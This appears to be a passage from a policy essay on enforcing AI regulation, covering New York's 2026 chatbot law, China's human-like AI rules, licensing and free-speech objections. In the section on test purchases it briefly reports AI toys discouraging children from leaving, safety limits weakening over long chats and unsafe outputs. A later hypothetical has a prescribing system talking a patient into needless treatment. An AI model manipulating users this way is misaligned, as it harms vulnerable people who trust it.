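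Banks mixed proprietary trading with market making for clients before the Volcker Rule took effect, when this was still legal. *Proprietary Trading* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports that the six largest American bank holding companies had run 26 desks openly devoted to proprietary trading. Some banks had put these traders on separate floors, with their own elevators and computer systems. But proprietary trading also went on elsewhere. One regulator told GAO about a market-making desk where traders could hold more than clients needed if the traders had a view on where prices were going.

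GAO could measure only the openly proprietary desks, which lost a combined $221 million over four and a half years, because the banks kept no separate records of proprietary trading anywhere else. Senators Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin, who had written the rule, objected that these desks accounted for "just a fraction" of the activity. According to *GAO*, a news story about the audit in The Hill, they compared the auditors to a man who looks for his lost keys under a lamp because that is where the light is. The criticism described the result fairly, but the auditors had no other records to examine.

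The regulators responded mainly by making banks produce evidence. GAO notes in its follow-up that the final rule of December 2013 included a detailed schedule of trading data for banks to report. A desk that claimed to be making markets also had to estimate its customers' reasonably expected near-term demand, so that an examiner could compare the estimate with what the desk held. Most banks had never collected the data for such estimates, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's note *Federal Reserve Finds First Bank in Violation of the Volcker Rule*. Regulators could now see positions that were hard to explain by customers' needs, though they still could not observe a trader's motive.

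The best available study, *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021), suggests that this helped. It used confidential data on the trading profits of 13 banks, which held about 90 percent of the industry's trading assets, from January 2013 to June 2017 to estimate how much each bank's profits rose and fell with the stock market. The connection was strong before the rule, even on desks that did not specialize in shares, and disappeared afterward. The study estimated that the banks reduced their exposure to the stock market by up to about $13 billion.

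The reporting duty took effect in stages over two and a half years, so Falato and colleagues could compare banks that had to report with banks that did not have to yet. A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because many other things changed for banks in those years. The reporting duty accounted for between half and two-thirds of the total reduction in risk. Banks that were exempt from reporting showed no drop in risk when the first group began to report.

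The improvement was uneven. Banks' exposure to credit risk (the risk that borrowers will not repay) did not fall, and the reporting duty seems to have increased their exposure to changes in the dollar's value. That increase fits a shift toward kinds of trading that the rule exempted.

Other evaluations are less favorable. The AFR Education Fund (2018), an advocacy group that supports the rule, reported that trading still made up as large a share of revenue at the biggest trading banks as before. This is consistent with Falato and colleagues' finding that revenue barely changed but became less variable, as one would expect if banks had replaced bets with fees. A 2016 study by Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte, cited in *The Case against the Volcker Rule* (Press and Berlau, 2017), is harder to reconcile with that finding because it found that affected banks had raised their trading risk. Falato and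 colleagues' later study deserves more weight because it had weekly profit data and could compare banks that started reporting at different times. But Falato and colleagues work for the Federal Reserve, which helps enforce the rule, and outsiders cannot obtain the data to repeat the analysis.

Proving a particular violation has been much harder than reducing risk across the industry. In April 2017 the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank $19.7 million, its first penalty under the rule. The Federal Reserve (2017) said the bank had failed to maintain an adequate compliance program and had not properly carried out required analyses of its market-making, but it did not announce a finding that the bank had engaged in proprietary trading. According to Orrick's (2017) summary of the order, poor reporting of the required measurements had limited the bank's ability to monitor its traders. Regulators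 could more easily show that records were missing than what a trader had intended.

Personal responsibility may have helped in that case. The rule required the chief executive to sign an annual statement about the compliance program, which gave the executive a reason to ask questions before signing. The statement that Deutsche Bank's co-chief executive signed in March 2016 identified weaknesses in the program.

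A large profit does not prove illegal trading either. Business Insider's *A 34-year old trader at Goldman Sachs made a $100 million profit* (2016) recounted how the trader made about that much in a few months in 2016 by buying junk bonds from clients anxious to sell and selling them later at higher prices. Both a market-maker serving customers in a falling market and a speculator would trade this way. BloombergQuint's *Goldman Sachs's Debt-Trading Miss Makes Case for Volcker Rule*, an opinion column, asked how anyone could earn so much without taking substantial risk, but such suspicion is not a finding that the trades were illegal.

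*Impact of the Volcker Rule on the Trading Revenue* (Modig, Inanoglu and Lynch, 2025) examined the market panic of early 2020. It compared the actual daily profits of 21 large trading firms with the profits they would have made by keeping the previous day's positions. The ten largest together earned an average of $336 million a day over about 100 trading days and lost money on only three days. Keeping the previous day's positions would have lost them a little on average. Modig and colleagues think the difference is consistent with fees and with wider gaps between buying and selling prices. But actual profit also includes trades opened and closed within the day, so the comparison could miss short-lived bets. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out some proprietary trading.

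By then the regulators had decided to ask for less evidence. *Volcker Rule* (2019), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), lists the changes. Regulators stopped presuming that a bank was trading for the short term if it held a security for 60 days or less. Only banks with significant trading operations still had to report data or provide the chief executive's statement. The agencies also stopped collecting several measurements, including how sensitive a bank's positions were to market risks, which is close to what Falato and colleagues had used to judge the rule.

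The regulators also began to presume that a trading desk was making markets legitimately if it stayed within internal limits that the bank had designed around customer demand. *Agencies Finalize Elements of Volcker 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, adds that they dropped, subject to conditions, a proposed duty to report breaches of those limits. Better Markets (2019), an advocacy group, called the presumption self-policing. That is harsh, since examiners can still question how a bank sets its limits, but the change makes the bank's own judgment central to the test.

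The public cannot easily tell how much difference this made. In a 2019 press release, *Mientras los reguladores consideran una reforma financiera más profunda*, Merkley's office listed trading losses and revenue swings that he considered signs of substantial non-compliance, though "not conclusive". The office also said regulators still had not released enforcement data that he and other members of Congress had been requesting for years.

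A technical-domain mandate would face the same difficulty if it let developers keep models of human behavior for some purposes, such as safety testing. A developer could use the same model, with nearly the same prompts, to study manipulation and to improve its sales pitch. To tell these uses apart later, an inspector would need logs of who ran the model, what they asked and which team received the answers. The banks had no comparable records until the law required them, and an AI developer might not keep them either unless the mandate made them a condition of the exemption.

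## Banning categories of product

Anyone can buy and test a product on sale, so a regulator enforcing a ban starts with better evidence than bank examiners had about traders' motives. Such a ban needs a definition of the category, a prohibition, and an official with the power to test products and take sellers to court, and it usually includes exemptions. In a technical-domain mandate, most disputes would be about the exemption, because firms would argue that their products qualify for it.

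New York has already enacted a similar exemption for another purpose. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, restricts how chatbots may behave with users under 18, but it exempts systems for "research or technical assistance" that cannot talk about anything else.

### What the New York law forbids

Section 1800 defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that takes written or spoken language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This definition fits almost any chatbot, including general assistants, tutors and coding tools, not just the artificial friends the name suggests.

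The section then lists twelve "unsafe" features. A product has one of them if its output, at any point in a conversation, suggests that it is human or has feelings, implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, presents personal opinions, or flatters. Unprompted questions about the user's emotions also count, as does using personal information the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The list also covers sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, drug abuse or secrecy. The attorney general can add further features that simulate companionship.

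The law restricts only how products behave, which makes it a use-side rule. A model that could flatter a child expertly is legal as long as the product built on it doesn't do so.

Section 1801 lets operators provide these features to a user in New York only if they have checked the user's age by a permitted method and do not know the user to be a minor. The law treats users as minors only if the operator actually knows that they are under 18, so without the age check an operator could avoid the restriction by never asking users' ages. The restriction therefore also covers adults whose age the operator has not checked. Until more detailed state rules on age checks take effect, section 1804 lets operators accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

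Section 1801 also contains the exemptions. A customer-service system is exempt if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The same condition applies to systems that an operator offers solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. A business's internal systems are exempt without that condition.

Section 1802 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who must run a website for complaints and can take a firm to court if it has committed a violation or is about to. The court can order the firm to stop, to give up its profits and to pay up to $25,000 per violation. The law does not specify what counts as one violation. If each affected user counts, the operator of a chatbot with 10,000 unchecked users in New York could owe up to $250 million, but if a court treats one bad design choice as one violation, the operator would owe at most $25,000.

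The court can also order the destruction of "unlawfully obtained data" and of any algorithm trained on it. The law regulates how AI is used, but this penalty applies to the model itself and could hurt a firm far more than a fine. A firm could lose a model trained on children's conversations it had kept illegally, but would probably keep one trained only on data it had a right to use, however badly the chatbot behaved. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that a firm has deleted every copy.

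The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about nine weeks after the signing, so no court has interpreted it yet. Its wording may still change. MultiState's bulletin *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* explains that New York governors can have a law's wording revised after the legislature has adjourned, through chapter amendments.

### How the exemptions changed

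The inability test was a later addition to the bill. The New York State Senate printed three versions: *S. 9051* (2026), then *S. 9051--A* (2026), then version B, which became law.

| | First print | Version A | Version B (the law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Exempt | Exempt if unable to respond on other topics and limited to direct replies | Exempt if unable to respond on other topics |
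| Research and technical assistance | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt if unable to respond on other topics |
| Internal use | Exempt for companies and for state and local agencies | Same | Exempt for business entities |
| Chatbot calling itself "I" | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who can sue | Injured people and the attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | 180 days after becoming law | Same | January 1, 2027 |

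Version A tightened the exemption for customer service, presumably because a firm could otherwise have called almost any chatbot a service agent. Version B exempted technical tools for the first time, on the same condition. It also brought the start date forward. Under the 180-day rule, the law would have taken effect in late April 2027.

The Business Council, which lobbies for employers in New York State, opposed the bill. Its *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects mainly to the bill's broad definition, which covers homework tools, language-learning apps, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The Council argued that none of these poses the dangers of a companion chatbot, and preferred the definition in New York's existing law on AI companions, which covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship. It also complained that the bill had no exemption for education,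 and that a tutoring program could break the rule on personal opinions by telling a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer".

Some of the Council's complaints are out of date. The law no longer bans the word "I" and no longer lets injured people sue under it. It also no longer holds the developers of the underlying model responsible along with the operator. But version B barely changed the definition the Council disliked most, mainly renaming the term from "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion".

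The bill's supporters wanted that breadth. Senator Kristen Gonzalez wrote the bill with Attorney General Letitia James and the child-safety group Common Sense Media. In its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, the group argues that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companion apps, and that both can do the same kinds of harm. It adds that pupils who start with schoolwork and drift to personal matters are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend, but it gives no figure for how often that happens. There is some evidence that young people use ordinary chatbots for personal advice. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a RAND study in which 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous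 or stressed.

The supporters have the better argument on the definition. A law limited to products that present themselves as companions would miss many of these conversations and encourage companies to relabel their products. The Council's objection to the list of features is stronger. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that follows such legislation, raised a similar concern and has no evident stake in the bill's defeat. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes her asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Such vagueness also weakens the incentive to comply.

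### A coding assistant that answers personal questions

Suppose a firm sells a coding assistant, built on a general-purpose model, to anyone with an email address. A 16-year-old using it to fix a game she is writing tells it that the program keeps crashing, that she feels useless, and that she doesn't know whether to tell her parents she is failing computer science. The assistant replies with sympathy and sensible advice.

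The product is a covered AI companion because it converses in ordinary language and adapts to what the user writes. The firm can truthfully say that it offers the assistant solely for technical help, but the exemption also requires the assistant to be "unable" to respond on other topics. The assistant has just responded on one, so the exemption does not apply.

The firm might then instruct the assistant to refuse personal questions. Whether that would be enough depends on what "unable" means. If it describes the model, it would exclude nearly every coding assistant on the market, since the models behind them learned from general human writing. If it describes the product, it would allow a general-purpose model behind a filter, provided the filter never let an off-topic answer through. The second reading fits the text better, because the law defines a covered AI companion as a system with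 an interface. A court might also accept a product that refuses most of the time, but "unable" is an odd word for that. Lei and colleagues' tests with disguised off-topic questions suggest that instructions alone would not satisfy either of the first two readings.

Coding poses a further difficulty because software can be about anything. A student may need help with an app that reminds patients to take their pills, or a program that scores a depression questionnaire. She could also ask for a program that prints encouraging messages to someone who feels like a failure at school. That is an ordinary programming exercise, and the answer would contain the same advice as before, inside quotation marks. A filter that blocked it would also block much legitimate work.

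Systems that clearly pass the inability test mostly don't need the exemption. A theorem prover that accepts only formal statements has no natural-language interface, and a telephone menu with recorded replies is not generative, so the law covers neither. If courts read "unable" strictly, the exemption for technical assistance will protect almost nothing. Courts are reluctant to treat part of a statute as pointless, so they may apply the test to the product rather than the underlying model. A legislature that copied the phrase into a technical-domain mandate could then inadvertently approve general-purpose models with filters, unless it stated that the model itself must lack the ability.

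A coding assistant that fails New York's test can stay on sale, which a mandate would not allow. The firm only has to check users' ages, or withhold the listed features from minors and from users whose ages it hasn't checked.

The same assistant needs no filter if a business uses it internally, so an employer can let its programmers ask it about their marriages as well as their code. This exemption is reasonable in a law about children, since few employees are minors. If a mandate to restrict AI to technical domains had the same exemption, companies could use any human-facing system on their own staff. What developers do with models they never release is a separate and larger problem.

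### Test purchases and scripted conversations

An official can investigate a chatbot by using it as a customer. The official opens an account from New York, notes how the operator checks age, works through a set of prepared conversations and saves the transcripts. No child has to take part, because the law protects users whose age the operator has not checked. An adult official who gets the forbidden features without an age check has therefore found a violation.

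This method works very well for some of the rules. To test the age check, the official claims to be an adult, offers no proof and sees whether the restricted features appear. To test the rule on memory, the official mentions a panic attack on Monday evening, then logs in again on Tuesday and asks for help with a study schedule. If the reply brings up the panic attack, the transcript is close to conclusive evidence of a violation. The rule against flattery is harder to test, because reasonable people may disagree about whether a compliment was deserved. The official will learn least about the rule against letting user engagement override safety, because the best evidence of what a firm optimized for is in its own records.

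Tests of AI toys show why a few quick questions are not enough to judge a toy's safety. In 2025 the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organization, tried four toys marketed for children between 3 and 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. PIRG reported that the toys' safeguards varied and sometimes broke down entirely, and that two toys at times discouraged testers from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Hughes (2026), in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, describes a PIRG report from November 2026 which found that safety limits weakened the longer a child talked to a toy, a problem that a five-minute test would have missed. Common Sense Media found that 27 percent of the toy outputs it tested were inappropriate.

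Both groups campaign on child safety and could choose which toys to test and what to ask, so their figures are a poor guide to the average toy. But proving a violation doesn't require representative figures, because a single transcript of a toy telling a child where to find matches proves that the toy can do it.

Clean transcripts prove much less. Suppose a product breaks a rule in a share r of its conversations, and an official holds n conversations that are a fair sample of the real ones. The probability of seeing no violation is

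(1 − r)ⁿ

If a chatbot breaks the rule in 1 percent of conversations, the chance that 300 test conversations will all be clean is about 5 percent. After 300 clean conversations, the official can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. But a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could still break the rule almost 10,000 times a day. More testing would lower that ceiling but never bring it to zero, as the word "unable" requires.

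The calculation also assumes better testing conditions than the official would have. Test conversations are not a fair sample, because officials write the scripts and teenagers will type things no official thought of. A firm can replace the model the day after the test, making the result out of date. A dishonest firm might recognize the official's account and give it a more cautious version of the product.

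The inability test therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Courts ordinarily expect whoever claims an exemption to show that it applies. The official could then defeat the claim with a single answer from the product about a user's love life. The firm would have a harder job, because its own clean transcripts are no better evidence of inability than the official's. It would need evidence about the design, such as records of the training data or a closed list of possible outputs, and a mandate could grant the exemption only to firms that hand over such evidence. If the official instead had to prove that a product could respond off topic, firms would need only filters good enough to pass the official's scripted tests.

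### How other bans define their targets

New York's law is one of many. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and lists bans on minors' access separately from rules on content.

The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in Congress in October 2025, would bar minors from using AI companions. It defines these as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. As introduced, its definition of a chatbot excluded programs that are limited to contextual replies and cannot respond on a range of topics outside a narrow purpose. Federal and New York drafters therefore used nearly the same inability test, which would be equally hard to apply in both places. Newer federal bills set conditions rather than ban minors' access. One bill, described in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan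 bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children. China also sets conditions for human-like AI services.

Critics think access bans are too broad. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are copying age verification and blanket bans from social media policy, where she considers them ineffective. She also argues that such bans cut children off from useful tools, and she prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A technical-domain mandate would face the same criticism on a much larger scale because it would cut off adults too.

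New York's ban on AI toys, which Hochul signed on November 24, 2026, is narrower than the chatbot law. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* covers children's toys with a built-in "AI companion", and it uses the older definition of a companion that the Business Council had wanted for chatbots. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) points out that a bear that plays a recorded bedtime story is therefore probably legal. The ban begins on February 22, 2027, and lasts five years while state agencies study the risks. Hughes reports that it applies to toys marketed to children of 12 and under, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A maker could try to avoid the ban by labeling a plush rabbit "for ages 13 and up", and the state would then have to argue from the toy itself that it is marketed to younger children.

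Illinois defines what it bans by the service provided. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for notes and scheduling, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, which gives app makers a reason to call their products wellness coaches. It is unclear how far the law applies to general-purpose chatbots that many people use for therapy but that are not advertised for it.

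Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to banning human modeling itself. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the ban covers this function only in certain places, the same software may be legal in a shop that uses it on customers. The European Commission's guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. The ban therefore does not cover using a language model to identify unhappy employees from their messages, although general-purpose models do this kind of human modeling well.

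Unlike New York's chatbot law, the EU ban applies inside companies. Test purchases are of little use there, because an official who buys the software learns what it can do but not which employers use it on their staff. The most likely witnesses are the employees, who may not know that the camera in the meeting room does more than record.

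## Licensing systems that deal with people

A licensing system requires a firm to apply to the regulator before launch, whereas a ban leaves the regulator to find offenders. The firm must supply evidence that its product meets the legal standard and accept conditions, which usually include regular reports. If the firm breaks the conditions, the regulator can narrow, suspend or revoke the license.

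A licensing law can put the burden of proof on the firm, so that a product stays off the market if the firm's evidence is inconclusive. New York's exemption for technical chatbots, by contrast, could be almost useless or very generous, depending on whether the firm or the attorney general has to show what a product cannot do. Licensing also gives the regulator test results and training records while it can still prevent harm, without going to court for them. Selling a companion chatbot without a license becomes a very easy violation to prove, because it is illegal however well the chatbot behaves.

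A license can also make deterrence stronger, because a firm that breaks the rules may lose its permission as well as pay a fine. If V is the future profit that depends on the license, the firm complies when

p × (F + V) > G

The invented firm gained $200 million by secretly using a forbidden model in-house, with a 5 percent chance of a $100 million penalty, for an expected loss of $5 million. If it also stood to lose a licensed chatbot business worth $5 billion, its expected loss would be $255 million, and it would comply. This works only if the law lets the regulator revoke the license over the hidden model, and it does not deter a firm with no licensed products. The regulator must also be willing to revoke the license, which is difficult when millions of people use the service.

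### China's rules for human-like AI

China has the closest thing to a national license for deploying AI that interacts with people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other agencies published the Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, has translated the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures apply to services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and offer the public in China sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support.

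Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, provided the service does not involve sustained emotional interaction. A homework helper that becomes a pupil's confidant over several months could therefore lose the exclusion. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) presents the exclusion of task-oriented tools as unconditional.

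The Chinese rule's condition is easier to meet than New York's inability test. A coding assistant can lose the New York exemption by giving a single sympathetic reply to a failing student. Its treatment under the Chinese rule would depend on whether such exchanges were sustained, which is a workable test for ordinary assistants.

Providers must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office when they

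- launch a human-like service or add such features to an existing one,
- make a major change to the service through new technology,
- reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or
- face a risk that could affect national security or the public interest.

The CAC can add other triggers, and officials can demand an assessment at any time. The user thresholds do not exempt small services, because every launch triggers an assessment. A firm that kept its app at 99,000 monthly users would avoid only a further assessment, so it has little reason to redesign the app to stay below the threshold.

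The report has to cover the provider's safeguards, its handling of training data, its response to users in crisis, its protection of minors and the elderly, complaints, and the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Much of this information is unavailable to a test purchaser. For example, an official using the app can check whether it reminds users to take a break after two hours, as the Measures require, but can't see how many teenagers talk to it after midnight.

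The Measures still fall short of a full license. Providers assess themselves, and the text does not require them to wait for the provincial office's approval. The office reviews the reports on paper once a year. If a provider has not done its assessment properly, the office can order a new one or inspect the premises. Providers must also file details of their algorithms under rules from 2022.

App stores do more of the gatekeeping. Article 25 requires them to check an app's assessment and filings, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, interprets this as a check before an app is listed. App stores are useful for this because they are separate companies and can see at once whether the paperwork exists, though they have no obvious way to tell whether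 it is true.

Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if the violation endangered someone's life or health and did actual harm. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026, so the maximum fine would be less than a thousandth of a yuan per user. The main threat to a large provider is the power to stop new registrations or shut the service down, which is V in the formula rather than F.

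### What the companies did in July

The largest platforms reacted before anyone had penalized them. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* reports that Tencent's Yuanbao shut down its user-built AI characters on June 30, and that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would do the same. Some of those characters imitated dead relatives or had kept a user company every day for two years. All three companies kept their general-purpose assistants running.

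This is impressive compliance with a rule whose fines hardly matter. The companies removed the feature that most obviously counted as companionship. Because the rule restricts how models are used, they did not have to change what the underlying models had learned about people. Users can presumably still ask a general assistant for sympathy.

Some of the demand moved to other companion apps. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns, and smaller companion apps kept running. Maoxiang's privacy policy of July 15 said only that the app "may" require age verification, and young users can get around identity checks by registering with an adult's number. Just Security points out that if users move to small apps that delay compliance, regulators will again discover harm only after it has happened.

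Nobody has defined sustained emotional interaction precisely either. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards. Hong would count a dialogue as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system is actively recognizing the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". An inspector could judge the style from a transcript, but the other two criteria concern what happens inside the system, and a language model has no separate emotion detector to check.

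In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese social science journal, 董 and 汪 (2026) suggest looking instead at whether the exchanges continue over time, draw on the user's history, go beyond the task to offer comfort, and serve mainly to build a relationship. Regulators could determine most of this from logs. But the statutory wording 董 and 汪 propose covers services with emotional relationships as a main function or feature, which would give companies a reason to describe companionship as a minor extra.

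### Why the scope narrowed

The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published on December 27, 2025 could have covered far more. It applied to products that imitate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with people, according to the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). Singer and Sheehan observed that nearly every public chatbot fits that description, since most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* has an English translation of the draft.

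| | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction |
| Tools excluded in the article on scope | None listed | Customer service, question answering, work, education and research tools, if they involve no sustained emotional interaction |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
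| A user who threatens suicide | A human operator takes over | The provider must step in with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Guiding principle | Sound development and governance by law | Adds equal weight for development and security |

The final text gives no reason for the changes, but the most likely one is cost to the industry. In February, Singer and Sheehan predicted that the CAC would not impose such strict duties on all chatbots, because the limits on training data would damage China's competitiveness. They also predicted that the consent rule in particular might be softened. Both predictions came true. The other changes in the table also made compliance cheaper, or at least put more emphasis on development.

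A second explanation is the regulators' workload. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese law firm's commentary, says the exclusions avoid a blanket rule for the whole industry and let officials concentrate on the services where emotional manipulation is most likely. 董 and 汪 make a similar point about scarce regulatory resources. The two explanations are compatible, and neither comes from the agencies.

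China's regulators are used to imposing heavy duties on AI companies, but they still narrowed rules that might have covered every chatbot. That should discourage a legislature that wants a technical-domain mandate. Article 6 also encourages providers to expand into companionship for the elderly and care for children, which such a mandate would forbid.

### Permission to treat acne and to drive

Some American licenses cover a much narrower activity, which the firm declares in advance. Since October 5, 2026, a pilot in Utah has let an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne medicine to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions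 afterward for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

The stages match what the evidence can support. If the physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent. If they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6 percent. These figures assume that the physicians catch every mistake and that later patients resemble the early ones, but they are better evidence than scripted test conversations because they come from real patients. They would be less reliable after a change to the model, so a license of this kind should require the firm to return to an earlier stage after a major update.

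A breach would be easy to see in Utah because every decision produces a prescription. Anyone can compare the prescription with the list to see whether the system exceeded its permission, and the reviewing physician can judge whether the choice was sensible. The prescription shows much less about the conversation that led to it. If the system talked a nervous patient into treatment she did not need, the record might look normal.

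California's driverless-car permits depend on a similar declaration. A manufacturer must specify the roads and conditions in which its cars will drive themselves, and the state can restrict the permit without canceling it. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million weekly rides on city streets.

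The state could act before a crash because the cars misbehaved on public roads, in one case in front of the police. It could also impose a sanction proportionate to the problem. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, so stopping the whole service might have made the streets more dangerous. A regulator that can withdraw part of a permission is more likely to use its power than one that must choose between a warning and a shutdown.

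A regulator that depends on a firm for details may not learn the full story of even a public accident. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this but later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, which is a good argument for making honest reporting a condition of every license.

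Chatbot conversations take place in private, where no equivalent of the highway patrol can observe them, and the person best placed to notice manipulation is the one being manipulated. A license for human-facing AI would therefore have to provide for outside monitoring, for example by requiring providers to keep logs and let outside reviewers read a random sample with users' names removed. The domain would also be harder to declare. An official can check a list of creams or a map of permitted roads, but "engineering help" has no such boundary, as the example of the student with the crashing program showed.

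### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, still a proposal in early December 2026, would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced AI model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes it as one of three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most capable models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

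The bill would license models by capability, whether or not they deal with people. A companion chatbot built on a small, old model could be sold without approval, while a sufficiently advanced theorem prover might need approval even if it never produced a sentence of English. A technical-domain mandate would instead require approval for the chatbot and not for the theorem prover.

Capability is the better criterion for dangers such as help with weapons, where a model that knows only chemistry may do more harm than one that is good at charming people. It also leaves less room for relabeling, because a new product description does not change what a model can do. But a capability criterion would not produce the kind of AI that Hubinger described, because an approved model could be as good at predicting people as the regulator would tolerate. And a rule that applies at release does not by itself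 cover a model that a developer keeps in-house, which is one reason some legislators also want government evaluators inside the companies.

Regulators could use the two kinds of license together, examining the most capable models most closely and requiring a further permit for products that interact with people. Aguirre's tiered licensing plan is somewhat similar in that it sorts systems by their combination of properties.

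### Free speech and other objections

In the United States, a license to converse with the public would face a serious constitutional challenge. American courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, which means requiring people to get the government's permission before they speak. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films before cinemas could show them. It held that the censor had to bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a court. If the same rules applied to chatbots, a license would lose most of its appeal, because it could not place the burden of proof on the firm.

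Defenders can answer that a chatbot's output may not count as protected speech. 段 and colleagues discuss a case that a mother brought against the company Character.AI in a Florida federal court after her teenage son's suicide. At an early stage, the court did not accept that a language model's output is automatically protected. It also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, as distinct from what the chatbot expressed, to go ahead. The parties later settled, as Singer and Sheehan mention, so the case never produced a final ruling on the point and gives only weak support for a national licensing system.

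Another answer is that governments already license people who give advice for a living, such as doctors. This argument is more persuasive for a system that prescribes medicine, because a prescription has legal effects of its own. It is much less persuasive for a license that covers all advice, persuasion and companionship, which comes close to licensing conversation. It would be safer for a legislature to license specific functions, such as prescribing, and address the rest through rules on age checks or the use of stored personal information, although this would give up much of the mandate.

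Delay is a more practical worry. AI companies update their models often, and if every update needed approval, users would spend much of their time on older and perhaps less safe versions. A waiting period would also deprive some people of help they value. Just Security cites a study in the medical journal JAMA in which 91.7 percent of the young Americans who had asked chatbots for mental health advice said it helped, though such self-reports are weak evidence that the advice did them good. Deadlines for decisions would reduce delay, as would Utah's method of letting a system start under close supervision instead of waiting for complete evidence. China requires a new assessment only when new technology changes a service significantly, though companies will tend to consider their own changes minor.

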